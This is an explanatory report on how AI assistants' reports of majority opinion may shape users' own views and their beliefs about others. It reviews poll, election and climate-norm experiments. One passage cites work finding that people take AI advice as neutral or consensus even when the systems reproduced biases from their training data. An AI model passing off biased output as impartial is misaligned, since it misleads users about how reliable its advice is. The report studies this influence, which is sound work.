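# Effects of AI assistants reporting majority opinion on what users come to believe

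## What it means for an assistant to report what most people think

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often tell users what other people think. Sometimes the user asks for this, and sometimes it is part of a broader answer, for example in a summary of product reviews or at the end of a response about a political dispute. A "majority report" is any statement an assistant makes about what most people in some population think, with or without a figure.

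A majority report can change both what users think about a question and what they believe other people think. Few experiments have isolated either effect for AI assistants. The basic concepts and most of the evidence come from decades of research by psychologists and political scientists on similar kinds of information, mainly opinion polls, ratings and messages about scientific consensus.

### One sentence, three questions

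Suppose a city council proposes a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy times. A resident asks an assistant about it, and the answer includes "most people support it". The role of that statement in the answer depends on what the resident asked.

When a user asks "What do most residents think?", a sentence reporting the majority opinion fully answers the question. A good poll of residents could settle whether it is true.

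If the user asked "should I support it?", the statement that most residents support the charge becomes a reason to support it, or appears to. Popularity bears on the merits of the charge only indirectly. The other residents may know something about the traffic, or someone who believes in democracy may have some reason to support a policy that most people want. The statement may also do no more than make disagreement feel odd. Whether a majority counts as evidence at all depends on the issue.

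If a user asks whether a congestion charge will pass, a report of majority opinion is fairly weak evidence for a forecast. Gothenburg, in Sweden, introduced a charge in January 2013 despite low public support. *The Gothenburg congestion charge* (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2014) reports that every party on the city council came to support it because the revenue would help pay for a large infrastructure package that the national government would co-fund. In a consultative referendum in 2014, 57% voted against the charge, but the council kept it. In New York, 67% of the public backed an earlier plan that never took effect. The city's later plan took effect in January 2025, weeks after a poll in which 51% of voters statewide opposed it and 29% supported it (NY1, 2025). The New York polls were years apart and about different plans, so the contrast is rough, but a forecaster who knew only the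 majority opinion would have been wrong in all three cases.

### Four kinds of majority report

The sentence "most people support it" can also rest on very different things.

- A figure from a named survey. "In June 2025, 44% of New York State voters wanted Manhattan's charge eliminated and 37% wanted it to remain." These are real numbers, from the Siena College Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2025), and a user can look up the question, the dates and the method.
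- An estimate from the model's training. "Residents of big cities tend to oppose these charges before they start." Nobody polled anyone to produce this answer. The model absorbed polls, news stories and arguments during training, and the estimate is whatever came out of the mixture. A synthetic survey, in which a language model generates the answers instead of people, belongs here too, however many respondents it simulates.
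- A summary of supplied comments or reviews. "Most of the 400 comments you pasted oppose the charge." The user can check this against the comments, but it describes 400 comments and not the city.
- An unsupported "most people agree". "Most people agree that something has to be done about traffic." Behind this there is no survey, no set of comments and often no definite population.

All four can look alike in a chat window, but they fail in different ways. A survey figure can be out of date or describe the wrong people. An estimate from training data can be out of date without any sign of it, which matters for an issue like this one, where New York opinion shifted within months of the toll's start. A summary of comments is most likely to mislead when the user later repeats "most comments oppose it" as "most residents oppose it". An unsupported claim is hard to disprove because it doesn't specify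 whose opinion it describes.

### Public majorities and expert consensus

The resident who asks "should I support it?" might instead hear that most economists do. Economists are a different population, and they have usually been asked a different question. The Economic Society of Australia's *Congestion pricing* (2018) reports that 96% of a panel of economists agreed or strongly agreed that more congestion charges, with the proceeds used to lower other taxes, would make citizens better off on average. Panels in the United States and Europe answered the same question, also with almost no disagreement.

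Economists rarely agree more closely than this, but their agreement is still easy to misreport. The proposition concerns the average citizen. In the Kent Clark Center's *Congestion pricing*, the American economists David Cutler and Maurice Obstfeld commented on differences between people, Cutler pointing to huge geographic disparities in who gains and Obstfeld to possible distributional consequences. The proposition also assumes that the revenue is used to cut other taxes. In Gothenburg it went to infrastructure, and the largest item was a rail tunnel with a benefit-cost ratio of 0.45, meaning its benefits were worth less than half its costs. An assistant that told a Gothenburg resident "economists overwhelmingly support this" would have been reporting economists' near-unanimity about a different policy.

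Economists' majority view is probably more useful than residents' to a user deciding whether to support the charge, since economists study what such charges do. But it doesn't answer a question about what most residents think.

Users may also think an assistant is giving them a consensus view when it hasn't reported one. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper on language models as advisers, argues that people can easily take a model's advice for "neutral reason" or "the scientific consensus". It draws on studies of how people perceive AI, including one in which participants in medical scenarios saw AI systems as objective and impartial even when those systems reproduced biases from their training data. None of this work tests majority reports directly, but if the argument is right, users already treat some plain advice from an assistant a little like a report of what most experts think.

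### How opinions become a sentence

Oktar and Lombrozo (2025), in *How aggregated opinions shape beliefs*, review research on what they call aggregated opinion, meaning the collected, counted and summarised judgements of many people, such as a poll result or an average rating. They divide its production into five stages: sampling, measurement, collection, summarisation and presentation. They point out that even three options at each stage would give 243 varieties (3 to the fifth power). An assistant that quotes a poll works from the pollster's finished result, and it can restore details that a headline dropped or remove details that the pollster supplied. When it summarises comments or estimates opinion from its training, it carries out some of the earlier stages itself.

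A poll measures the opinions only of the population it samples. Siena interviewed registered voters across New York State. A plurality of New York City voters wanted the toll to remain, while voters in the downstate suburbs wanted it gone by 58% to 29%. The poll did not cover drivers from New Jersey, many of whom pay the toll, a gap that NY1 noted in an earlier Siena poll. Stockholm's referendum split the same way. Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* reports 53% in favour in the city and roughly 60% against in 14 surrounding municipalities, which voted on a somewhat different question. An assistant can specify the population ("voters statewide, including people who never drive into Manhattan") or obscure it with a word like "New Yorkers".

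A poll result tells us only how people answered the question they were asked. In June 2026 pollsters asked 500 Massachusetts voters whether they would pay to drive into downtown Boston if there were less traffic, and 69% said no. A Boston Globe reporter called this a blow to congestion pricing. Streetsblog Mass' *Globe/Suffolk Poll Confirms That Fewer Drivers Would Clog City’s Roadways* (2026) objected that the pollsters had never asked about support for the policy, and that many people who already take the train would also answer no. Streetsblog campaigns for this sort of policy, but the objection is correct. Answers can also depend on the area a policy covers. YouGov's *What do Londoners think about ULEZ in 2026?* (2026) found that Londoners back the city's low-emission zone for the congestion charge area but not for all of Greater London. An assistant that doesn't quote a poll's wording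 can turn "would you pay?" into "do you support?" without anyone noticing.

A question's wording can also give respondents cues. Siena's question attributed the case for the toll to Governor Hochul and the case against it to President Trump, so some respondents may have answered based on their views of the politicians. Because Siena's trend table for that question starts in March 2025, an assistant that reported a rise in support from 29% in December to 33% in March would be comparing answers to two different questions.

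Polls collect answers in different ways. Siena reached 499 of its 800 respondents by phone, some of whom completed the survey online, and took the other 301 from an online panel. Oktar and Lombrozo note that people admit more sensitive things in online surveys than face to face but also answer more carelessly, and that online surveys increasingly risk including answers written by AI. An assistant can mention a poll's method and date. If it has only a set of comments, it can say how they were collected, because people who write to a council about a road charge mostly feel strongly about it.

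Summaries leave out information by design. In the full Siena result, 44% chose eliminate, 37% chose remain, 13% were in the middle and 6% had no opinion, so no position had a majority. An assistant summarising this result could easily write "Most New Yorkers want it gone", which would be false. Averages leave out even more. A mean of 50 on a 100-point scale could describe a city of lukewarm residents or one split between zeros and hundreds. An assistant can include the spread of opinion and the share of people who are undecided.

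The last choice is how to present the result. Shoppers can judge a product worse when its rating is written as "3.8/5" than when it is shown as three full stars and one mostly full one. For polls, the most important choice is probably whether to show the uncertainty. Siena gives a margin of error of 4.4 points for a single percentage. The margin on the gap between two answers in the same poll is larger, here about 8 points, so a 7-point lead could be a tie. The March and May polls leaned the same way, which makes a tie less likely. An assistant can say "leaning against, but close" or give only the two percentages.

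### Beliefs about the charge and beliefs about the neighbours

A first-order belief is what a person thinks about the question itself, for example that the charge would cut traffic. A second-order belief is what a person thinks other people think, for example that most of the neighbours hate the idea. One can change without the other changing. A resident may learn that 60% of the city supports the charge and correct a mistaken belief about the neighbours, but still oppose the charge as firmly as before. Researchers use the term "pluralistic ignorance" when a whole group is wrong about what its own members think, as when most people on a street privately favour the charge but each believes that the others are against it.

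Several terms describe how first-order beliefs or votes change after people learn what the majority thinks. Marsh (1985), in *Back on the Bandwagon*, defines a bandwagon effect as one where information about majority opinion itself leads some people to adopt the majority view "for whatever reason". For example, a resident with no firm opinion reads that 60% support the charge and comes out in favour. An underdog effect is the reverse, a shift towards a position or candidate because it is reported to be unpopular or trailing, as when another resident reads the same figure and sides with the outnumbered shopkeepers. Reactance means moving away from a position because one feels pushed towards it, as when a resident who was leaning in favour decides that the assistant is steering them and turns against the charge.

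"Bandwagon" and "underdog" describe the direction in which opinion moves, and Marsh's "for whatever reason" leaves the cause open. Deutsch and Gerard (1955) distinguish two causes in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence is following others because their views seem like evidence. For example, a resident may accept the neighbours' view that a road is bad because they drive on it every day. Normative influence is following others in order to be accepted, as when a household doesn't want to be the only one on the street with a poster for the unpopular side.

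Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the influence of wanting to be right from that of wanting to fit in. They asked 101 students which of three lines matched a fourth. On 24 of 36 judgements, the other participants appeared to agree on a plainly wrong answer. Students who answered face to face, without first recording their own judgement, gave the same wrong answer as the others 7.08 times on average. Students who answered by pressing a button behind a partition did so 5.92 times. The average for partitioned students rose to 12.47 when the experimenters offered theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, which gave the students a reason to feel like members of a team.

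A person alone with an assistant is closest to the student behind the partition, so normative influence should be weaker there than in a room full of people, though it may not disappear. Each condition had only 13 to 15 students, and some of those behind partitions did not realise that their answers were anonymous. The user of an assistant also still has to live among the people whose opinions the assistant reports.

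### Conforming, learning and ignoring

Oktar and Lombrozo sort responses to aggregated opinion into conforming, learning and ignoring. In their example, someone who believes in climate change reads that 87% of a group deny it, and knows that the group is wrong more often than right. Conforming means shifting towards denial. Learning means becoming more convinced of climate change, because this group's agreement is evidence against a claim. Ignoring means keeping the same view as before.

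The example shows that learning can push a person away from the majority, which an observer might mistake for reactance. When the group is trustworthy, learning pushes the person towards the majority and looks exactly like conforming. Learning and conforming differ in what the person responds to. Someone who is learning should care about how many people answered, how reliable they are, and how dependent their judgements are, meaning how far they share a source or copy one another. The more dependent the judgements are, the fewer separate pieces of evidence they provide. Five hundred copies of one campaign letter against the charge, for example, are closer to one opinion than to five hundred. Someone who is conforming should care more about who the others are and whether they will find out what the person says.

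People seem to learn from majorities, at least in part. In one set of experiments that the review describes, participants saw how many judges had voted a statement true or false and then estimated the chance that it was true. A Bayesian model, which starts from a prior belief and revises it according to the strength of the evidence, predicted their estimates better than simpler rules such as following the majority. *A Comment on “Learning from Aggregated Opinion”* agrees that the Bayesian model did best overall but adds that other models better described a substantial share of individual participants. The average response can therefore hide large differences in how people interpret the same vote count.

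Majority opinion also informs people less directly than arguments do, by giving them evidence about how far to trust their own reasoning. If half your friends get a different answer to an arithmetic problem, you have a reason to recheck your working, though you have learned nothing about the rules of arithmetic. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence. It is different from a second-order belief, which is a belief about what others think.

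Researchers usually report the size of such shifts in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out people's answers are, so that they can compare studies that used different scales. Oktar and Lombrozo give the example of a belief measured on a 100-point scale with an SD of 20, where an effect of 0.1 SD is 2 points. If residents' support for the charge averaged 50 on that scale, a majority report with this effect would raise the average to 52. That shift is trivial for any one person, but if answers follow a bell curve, it would raise the share of residents above the midpoint from 50% to about 54%, which could decide a close referendum. Because the 2 points are an average, every resident might have moved by 2, or one in ten might have moved by 20 while the rest ignored the report.

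## How far poll results move people's opinions and votes

Telling people that a policy is popular, rather than unpopular, probably raises their average support for it by a few points on a 100-point scale. The effect is larger among people without a firm view and very small among people with strong views. On some divisive issues, a report of majority opinion can push people in the minority further from the majority view.

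The evidence comes from research on opinion polls and early election results. None of the researchers tested an AI assistant, but some showed participants a single sentence about what most people think, which is very close to an assistant's report of majority opinion.

### Why surveys and election totals mislead

When surveys ask people what they think and what they believe others think, the two answers tend to correlate, but this is weak evidence that polls influence opinion. People project their own views onto others, so a resident who likes the congestion charge will tend to overestimate how many of the neighbours like it. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect. It would produce a correlation even if no poll had ever changed anyone's mind.

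In a US survey, researchers asked people how likely they were to vote for each of three policies and what share of the public they thought supported it. For each extra point of public support that people perceived, their own support was 0.74 to 1.00 points higher, depending on the policy. In a separate US experiment, the same researchers showed respondents a public-support figure chosen at random. Each extra point raised people's own support by only about 0.14 points. Treating the survey correlation as the effect of polls would therefore overestimate that effect at least fivefold.

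Election totals can also hide changes in individual votes, because opposite shifts cancel out. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, followed 1,007 Polish voters through the month before the 2019 parliamentary election, when two parties were well ahead in the polls. Of the voters who started with a trailing party, 22.1% moved to a leading one, and 14.4% of those who started with a leading party moved to a trailing one. About one voter in six switched in total, but the share supporting a leading party only fell from 64.1% to 62.8%.

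Lammers and colleagues counted every switch, whatever the reason, and some of these voters must have changed their minds because of the campaign and not the polls. The Polish figures therefore don't measure how large the bandwagon and underdog effects were, but they show that both could be sizeable without showing up in the result. Averages from experiments can hide opposing reactions in the same way. If a majority report doesn't shift average opinion, either nobody reacted or two groups reacted in opposite directions.

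### Reported support chosen at random

The American experiment is the most useful for estimating the effect on policy opinions. It ran in late 2011 as part of a national online survey. The researchers asked 234 people to imagine referendums on reducing troop levels in Afghanistan, signing more free trade agreements, and using public money to finance election campaigns. Respondents gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that they would vote for each policy.

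After some questions on other topics, respondents saw a figure for the percentage of Americans who supported each policy, with a note that it came from combining the best available polls. In fact, a computer had picked the figure at random from 20% to 80%, in steps of five percentage points. Respondents then gave their own probability again. The researchers told them the true figures at the end.

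Raising the reported figure from 20% to 80% raised respondents' own support by 8.1 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 13. Initial answers had a standard deviation of 32.5, so this is an effect of 0.25 SD. Real polls on one policy rarely differ by 60 points, though, and a smaller comparison is more realistic. Suppose an assistant tells one group of residents that 60% of the city supports the congestion charge and tells another group that 40% does. If the American result carried over, the first group would end up 2.7 points more favourable than the second, or a little under 0.1 SD. (This assumes that the effect grows in a straight line with the reported figure. The researchers checked for curves and found no improvement in fit.)

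The size of the effect depended heavily on a person's initial level of support. For someone who started at 50, going from a reported 20% to a reported 80% raised support by about 19 points. The estimate is about 9 points for someone who started at 25 or 75, and approximately zero for someone who started at 0 or 100. Part of this could be an artefact of the scale, since a person already at 100 has no room to move up. Still, in the congestion charge example, the support of a resident who is exactly undecided would differ by about 6 points depending on which figure the assistant gave, while the support of a resident who is certain wouldn't differ.

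The researchers also reported each policy separately.

| | Free trade | Afghanistan | Public financing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in own support, reported 20% to 80% | 13.5 points | 6.3 points | 3.5 points |
| Approximate 95% interval | 5 to 22 | −2 to 14 | −5 to 12 |
| Respondents who started within a point of 50 | 20% | 14% | 15% |
| Typical guess at public support (median, separate study) | 50% | 71% | 35% |
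| Gap in support between strong Democrats and strong Republicans | 4 points | 26 points | 20 points |

Only the free trade result is distinguishable from zero. The researchers offer three plausible explanations for why it was the largest, which they call conjectures: free trade didn't divide people by party, more respondents were undecided about it, and people had little idea what the public thought, so they learned more from the poll figure.

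The differences between the policies may also be partly noise. The 10-point gap between free trade and public financing has a standard error of about 6 points if we treat the two estimates as independent, so chance could plausibly have produced it. Three policies are also too few to tell the three explanations apart. The finding about strength of opinion deserves more weight because it draws on all 702 answers.

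The experiment had other limits, including its small size. Respondents gave their second answer immediately after seeing the figure, so the experiment did not test whether the shift lasted until the next day. Each person saw only one figure per policy, whereas an assistant's users may hear the same thing repeatedly. Some respondents may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for, because they were asked the same question again right after seeing a poll result.

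Every respondent in the experiment saw some figure, which is the most important limit for anyone designing an assistant. The experiment measures the difference between hearing a high number and hearing a low one, but a designer deciding whether to mention the majority needs to know the effect of hearing a number rather than nothing. That effect depends on what users assumed beforehand. A resident who already thinks that 60% of the city supports the charge learns very little from a report that 60% do. In the follow-up study, people's guesses about public support had a standard deviation of 19 points, so the same reported figure would be higher than some supporters expected and lower than others expected.

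Roy, Singh and Fournier (2021), in *The Power of Polls*, set up a comparison closer to the designer's. They ran ten experiments with simulated election campaigns across Argentina, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and randomly assigned whether each participant had access to polls. They measured how people voted and how much information they looked for. Tests of assistants could usefully copy the second measure, because a user who hears what most people think might stop asking about the arguments.

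### Votes with money attached

*The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations* (Farjam, 2021) reports an experiment in which votes had consequences, unlike those in an imaginary referendum. Participants voted on how to distribute $1,200 between political organisations, most of them well known in American politics.

Farjam recruited 1,113 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each voted on four issues (abortion and families, the environment, firearms, and immigration), choosing among three organisations for each. For the environment, the options were Greenpeace, the National Wildlife Federation and the Heartland Institute, which denies climate change. Only some participants saw poll results before voting. Farjam also varied the electoral system, for example by adding a minimum share of the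 vote that an organisation had to reach.

When participants saw polls, the most popular option received an additional 7% of the votes on average. Those votes came from both the least popular options and those in the middle. The effect didn't depend on the electoral system, the issue or the participants' political attitudes.

This is a change in the share of votes, so it is not directly comparable with the much smaller 2.7 points in the congestion charge example, which was a change in average support. The share of votes can change more than average support does, as in the earlier example of a close referendum.

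Farjam's result is harder to reconcile with the idea that polls mainly move people on issues where they have no strong views. Americans have strong views about abortion and guns, and the poll effect was no weaker on those issues. One possible reason is that the participants were choosing organisations. Someone can be sure about environmental policy and still not care much whether the money goes to Greenpeace or the National Wildlife Federation.

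Some experiments find no shift. Farjam describes a 2018 experiment by Arnesen and colleagues in which participants saw continuously updated information about earlier participants' opinions but didn't move towards them. Farjam suggests that such experiments get this result because stating an opinion has no consequences, so people give whatever answer looks good. That can't be the full explanation, because people's answers did shift in the imaginary referendums, which had no consequences either.

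### Being ahead and gaining ground

A party's popularity is distinct from whether it is gaining or losing support. In *How Election Polls Shape Voting Behaviour*, Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of reported gains and losses on 3,011 Danish voters in January 2014. Each respondent read one of four fictional newspaper articles or, in the control group, none. Each article included a poll, a graph and comments from a political scientist. In two articles, the Social Democrats, then polling at about 21%, had gained or lost five points. In the other two, the much smaller Conservatives, at about 4%, had gained or lost two.

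For both parties, people who read about a gain were more likely to say they would vote for the party than people who read about a loss. The comparisons with the control group were less clear. Articles about gains increased support when the researchers pooled the two parties, but the evidence for either party alone was weak. Articles about losses had no detectable effect. The difference between the two effects was well within the range of chance, so these results do not show that good news moves voters more than bad news does.

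Dahlgaard and colleagues also found no differences by age, sex, education or previous vote. In their earlier report on the experiment, *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls*, they found no sign of an underdog effect either.

The Danish articles presented the poll with a headline, an expert's interpretation and a graph, and the graph for the Social Democrats had an axis that didn't start at zero. Dahlgaard and colleagues combined these elements on purpose, because newspapers present polls this way, but the poll figure alone may have had a smaller effect. An assistant supplies much less than these articles did if it only gives one sentence on what most people think, but roughly as much if it adds a chart and a comment about momentum.

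Neither Danish party was close to a majority, so these voters were responding to a trend. In *The Bandwagon Effect*, Barnfield found that trends and leads can work in opposite directions. Voters who saw polls showing Joe Biden ahead in their state in 2020 became less likely to vote for him, while those who saw polls showing Labour gaining support before the 2017 British election became more likely to vote Labour. The elections differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the findings suggest that "support has risen from 40% to 48%" and "48% support it, more than oppose it" could affect users differently even when both are true.

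Dahlgaard and colleagues, citing a 2008 review and meta-study by Hardmeier, say that earlier research leans towards a bandwagon effect. They also think small samples explain much of the inconsistency in the literature. This is reasonable, since an experiment with 200 people will often miss an effect of 0.1 SD and will usually overstate its size when it finds one.

### Brazil and India

Real elections occasionally resemble experiments. Lammers and colleagues cite research on Brazil and India as particularly strong evidence for a bandwagon effect and an underdog effect, respectively. In both cases, the evidence for the effect's direction is more convincing than the evidence for its size, and the Indian result has more than one possible explanation.

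In Brazil's 2018 presidential election, officials introduced fingerprint checks for 73.6 million voters. The fingerprint readers often failed, and queues built up, so some people were still waiting to vote when officials began to release results at 7 p.m. Brasília time. In the first round, those results showed Jair Bolsonaro with 48.8%, just short of the majority he needed to win outright, and Fernando Haddad with 26.1%.

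Researchers compared the 8,548 voting machines that closed after the release with the hundreds of thousands that closed before it. They adjusted for the length of the delay, turnout, and the age, sex and schooling of the voters. Bolsonaro's share was 5.7 points higher on the late machines, Haddad's was 7.4 points lower, and third-placed Ciro Gomes's was 2.0 points lower. In the second round, when just over 1,000 machines closed late, Bolsonaro's share was 11.8 points higher and Haddad's 12.1 points lower.

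The second round helps rule out strategic voting, in which people abandon a favourite who has no chance to keep out someone worse. With only two candidates left, voters have no strategic reason to drop the one they prefer. Blank and spoiled ballots also changed by less than a point in both rounds, which suggests that voters switched sides rather than just giving up on a losing candidate.

The size of the effect is hard to believe, however. The estimate covers all the votes on a late machine, including those cast before 7 p.m., and the researchers could not tell how many came afterwards. If a quarter of them did, those late voters would have had to swing towards Bolsonaro by 47 points to raise the machine's total by 11.8, which is an enormous swing in a polarised contest. The researchers found no sign that the areas with late machines had leaned towards the right in 2014, and queuing had no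 similar effect before the results came out. Even so, some other difference between late and punctual machines probably accounts for part of the gap.

Many Indian elections take place in phases over several weeks, and broadcasters used to publish exit polls (surveys of people who have just voted) after each phase. A national ban that took effect in February 2010 prohibits anyone from publishing exit polls until every phase is over. Chatterjee and Kamal (2019), in *Voting for the Underdog or Jumping on the Bandwagon*, compared states that vote in several phases, where exit polls could influence later voters, with states that vote on a single day, where they couldn't. They looked at how the difference between the two groups changed after the ban.

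The ban on exit polls raised the winning candidate's vote share by about 3.5 points in national elections from 1998 to 2014, and by about 3 points in a smaller comparison of state elections. Chatterjee and Kamal infer that exit polls had been reducing the winner's vote share, and they treat this as suggestive evidence of underdog voting.

According to the estimates, exit polls moved votes to candidates in third place and below, not to the runner-up. These candidates received about 5 points more in national elections when exit polls were allowed than under the ban. Sympathy for the underdog might explain this, but so might protest. As Chatterjee and Kamal mention, a voter who learns that the race is already decided can use the vote to express dissatisfaction with both main candidates.

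Another problem is that the main outcome is the vote share of each constituency's eventual winner, who may not have been the candidate the exit polls put ahead. In the state elections, only Bihar voted in several phases, so any other change in Bihar could have produced the result. Before the researchers adjusted for population, literacy and other characteristics, the estimated effect on the winner's vote share in those elections was only 0.7 points and indistinguishable from zero.

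Voters in the two countries also received very different information. Brazilians in the queue saw real results minutes before they voted, and friends messaged them about it, while Indians heard forecasts, often days or weeks in advance. Neither situation is much like reading a sentence from an assistant at home, and a designer could not safely use the numbers from either. The randomised experiments are a better guide to the size of the effect.

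### Who follows the majority and who resists it

Lammers and colleagues tested whether the bandwagon effect comes from a desire to join the winning side. They measured seven possible influences on switching among their Polish voters, including the need to belong, the wish to make one's vote count and knowledge of politics. Only knowledge clearly predicted moves from a trailing party to a leading one. The odds of such a move were about 40% lower for about every three additional correct answers (one standard deviation) on a 16-question quiz. The need to belong made no measurable difference.

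Lammers and colleagues conclude that voters who know little about politics were using a rule of thumb that the majority is probably right. This would be a crude sort of informational influence. If these voters had just been less settled in their choices, they should also have moved more often from leading parties to trailing ones, and there was no clear sign that they did.

Voters who cared more about equality, in the sense of helping those who have less, were more likely to move in the other direction, from a leading party to a trailing one. The odds of this switch were about 55% higher for each standard deviation increase in that concern. Both relationships were modest, and neither shows causation.

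Lammers and colleagues tested for cause in two experiments with about 200 people each, one in the United States and one in Europe. Participants imagined choosing between two candidates for an organisation's board, and read that either 90% or 10% of the other voters shared their choice. Some then read that time had passed and they had forgotten a little about the election. Others read that they had come to think it fair for both candidates to have a say in important decisions.

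Among Americans whose candidate was trailing, those who had "forgotten" rated their likelihood of switching at 4.0 out of 7, compared with 2.9 for those thinking about fairness. Among those whose candidate was leading, the order reversed: the ratings were 2.4 for forgetting and 3.6 for fairness. The European results showed the same pattern, although the difference among supporters of the leading candidate was small enough to be due to chance.

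These experiments are weaker evidence than they seem. Participants were more or less told what to feel. Because there was no neutral group, the gap between 4.0 and 2.9 could mean that forgetting made people follow the majority, or that thinking about fairness made them less likely to.

The Polish result still matters for assistants. If people follow majorities because they take popularity as a sign of quality, majorities can sway them even when they are alone with a chatbot, and those who know least about the question will be the easiest to sway. They are probably also the most likely to ask an assistant about it.

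Furth-Matzkin and Sunstein (2018), in *Social Influences on Policy Preferences*, used wording even closer to what an assistant might write. They asked participants to assume either that most Americans supported a proposed policy or that most opposed it, and then to give their own opinions. The policies were "nudges", which steer people without removing their freedom to choose, such as health warnings or automatic enrolment in a savings plan.

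Opinions often moved towards the stated majority, depending largely on how firm they already were. People with firm convictions moved less or not at all. Furth-Matzkin and Sunstein compare this with research on American federal appeals judges, whose colleagues on a panel influence them in many areas of law but not on abortion or the death penalty.

Furth-Matzkin and Sunstein also found some reactance on ideologically contentious policies, meaning that participants who learned they were in the minority could become more committed to their original view. They describe the effects as often relatively small and the support for some of their hypotheses as tentative, and they studied only a narrow range of policies.

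Even people with strong opinions probably rarely react to a reported majority by moving away from it (reactance). In the American experiment with random poll figures, respondents who began at 0 or 100 barely moved on average. If an assistant tells a resident who has fought the congestion charge for years that 60% of the city supports it, the resident will most likely still oppose it about as much as before.

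## What happens when people learn they were wrong about others' views

A majority report is most useful to a user who is wrong about what other people think. Correcting the mistake usually changes what the user believes about others' views, and some of that change can last at least two weeks, but the user's own opinion changes little, if at all. Effects on behaviour are small and have gone in both directions.

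Nearly all the evidence is about climate change, and none of it involves an AI assistant. But in most of these experiments people read a real survey figure with a line or two of explanation, which is close to what an assistant gives when it quotes a poll.

### How a group can be wrong about itself

Pluralistic ignorance can sustain itself. Suppose that on the street where most people privately favour the congestion charge, the opponents put up posters and write to the council. Supporters see the posters, assume they are outnumbered and keep quiet, so other supporters also conclude that few people agree with them. This can last for years even if everyone on the street understands the charge itself well.

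Oktar and Lombrozo describe a real case in which fraternity members overestimated how willing their fellow members were to discriminate against people from racial minorities, and then discriminated themselves, partly to fit in. In *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026) model mathematically how such errors form and change, and argue that they can trap whole societies in outdated norms.

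Climate policy is the standard modern example. In *Americans experience a false social reality*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) surveyed 6,119 Americans and found that almost everyone underestimated public support, by nearly half overall.

### Three routes from correction to action

*Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs* (Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways that learning that a view is popular could lead people to act on it. The distinctions come from the psychologists Dale Miller and Deborah Prentice.

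- Freedom to voice a view already held. A resident who has always liked the congestion charge learns that 60% of the city does too, and finally says so at a residents' meeting.
- Confidence that others will act too. A resident who likes the charge but thinks it has no chance learns that it is popular, and decides that signing a petition is worth the trouble.
- Treating others' agreement as evidence. An undecided resident concludes that the case for the charge must be better than it looked.

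Learning what others think can change someone's own opinion, as people often argue, but strictly only if they treat agreement as evidence. It may also lead a resident to speak up or sign a petition without changing their opinion, so an experiment that measures only opinions could miss a real effect on what people do.

### American donations

*Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports a March 2021 survey of 2,000 American adults. Of these, 62% said they tried to fight global warming and 79% said that people in the US should, but respondents' average guesses of these shares were 51% and 61%. The guesses were further off for some specific habits. For example, 73% thought people should regularly use alternatives to the private car, such as walking or public transport, but the average guess was 45%.

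In April the researchers asked 6,000 other people for the same two guesses. Some then learned the 62% figure, some the 79% figure, and a control group neither. Each person then decided how to divide $450 between themselves and a charity that offsets carbon emissions, and the researchers carried out 25 randomly chosen decisions with real money.

People who saw the 62% figure gave $12 (4.7%) more than the control group, and people who saw the 79% figure gave $16 (6.3%) more. Donations in the March survey had a standard deviation of $147, so the effects are about 0.08 and 0.11 SD. Support for climate policies also rose, by 0.09 and 0.07 SD, but willingness to protest, volunteer or contact officials didn't measurably change.

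The 62% figure had its largest effect on people who did not believe humans cause climate change. They gave $39 more, while there was no clear effect on people who did believe it. Feeling free to voice a view can't easily explain this, since these people had no hidden concern about the climate to act on. They may have taken other people's efforts as evidence, or not wanted to differ from the majority. The comparison was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

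It is also uncertain whether the corrections caused the extra donations. If they did, the increase should have come from people who had guessed too low. Those people did give more, by $15 and $19. But the estimates for people who had guessed correctly or too high were also positive, though too small to distinguish from zero, and the researchers could not show that the effect differed between the two groups. Some of the increase may come from reading any message about the climate just before a request for money. Andre and colleagues took sensible precautions against this, such as presenting the figure as feedback on a paid guess. They did not follow people up, and they say the effect of a single message may fade.

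### Two weeks later in Germany

Barnfield and colleagues surveyed 2,801 Germans shortly before the federal election of September 2021 and again surveyed 2,019 of them in October. Half of the original group saw a page of real poll results. According to these polls, 90% of people in Germany thought human activity contributes to global warming, 73% favoured taxing aviation fuel, and 84% said the government was not doing enough.

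Before the page appeared and again two weeks later, respondents guessed how many Germans agreed with each of five statements. They gave their own views right after the page and again at the follow-up. The table shows how people who saw the page differed from people who did not, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Statement | Guess about others after two weeks, everyone (percentage points) | Same, among the third with the lowest first guesses | Own agreement straight after the page (scale points) |
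|---|---|---|---|
| Government must take dramatic climate action | +3.2 (1.6 to 4.7) | +6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) | +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.11) |
| Tax all goods and services on their emissions | +2.8 (0.9 to 4.8) | +8.2 (4.8 to 11.6) | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.08) |
| Ban new petrol and diesel cars by 2030 | +2.3 (0.4 to 4.3) | +3.0 (−0.2 to 6.2) | +0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |
| Tax aviation fuel | +2.3 (0.5 to 4.2) | +4.8 (1.5 to 8.0) | +0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |
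| Humans are the main cause of warming | +1.6 (0.0 to 3.1) | +3.7 (0.9 to 6.5) | +0.02 (−0.05 to 0.09) |

People's guesses about others' views were still higher after two weeks, clearly so for four of the five statements. Most of the change came from people who had started with low guesses. Barnfield and colleagues didn't ask for guesses right after people saw the page, so we can't tell how much of the initial change had worn off.

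The page did not detectably change people's own opinions or their intentions to fly less, drive less or switch to renewable electricity in either survey. It did raise their expectations that parliament would pass drastic climate measures, an air travel tax and a carbon tax, by 0.09 to 0.15 points on a five-point scale. This fits the explanation that learning others' views works by raising confidence that others will act, but the effect had disappeared by the second survey. People may have forgotten the page, or they may have learned more about the next parliament from the election result than they could from any poll. Because the control group saw no message, the initial effect may also have been a reaction to seeing one, whatever its content.

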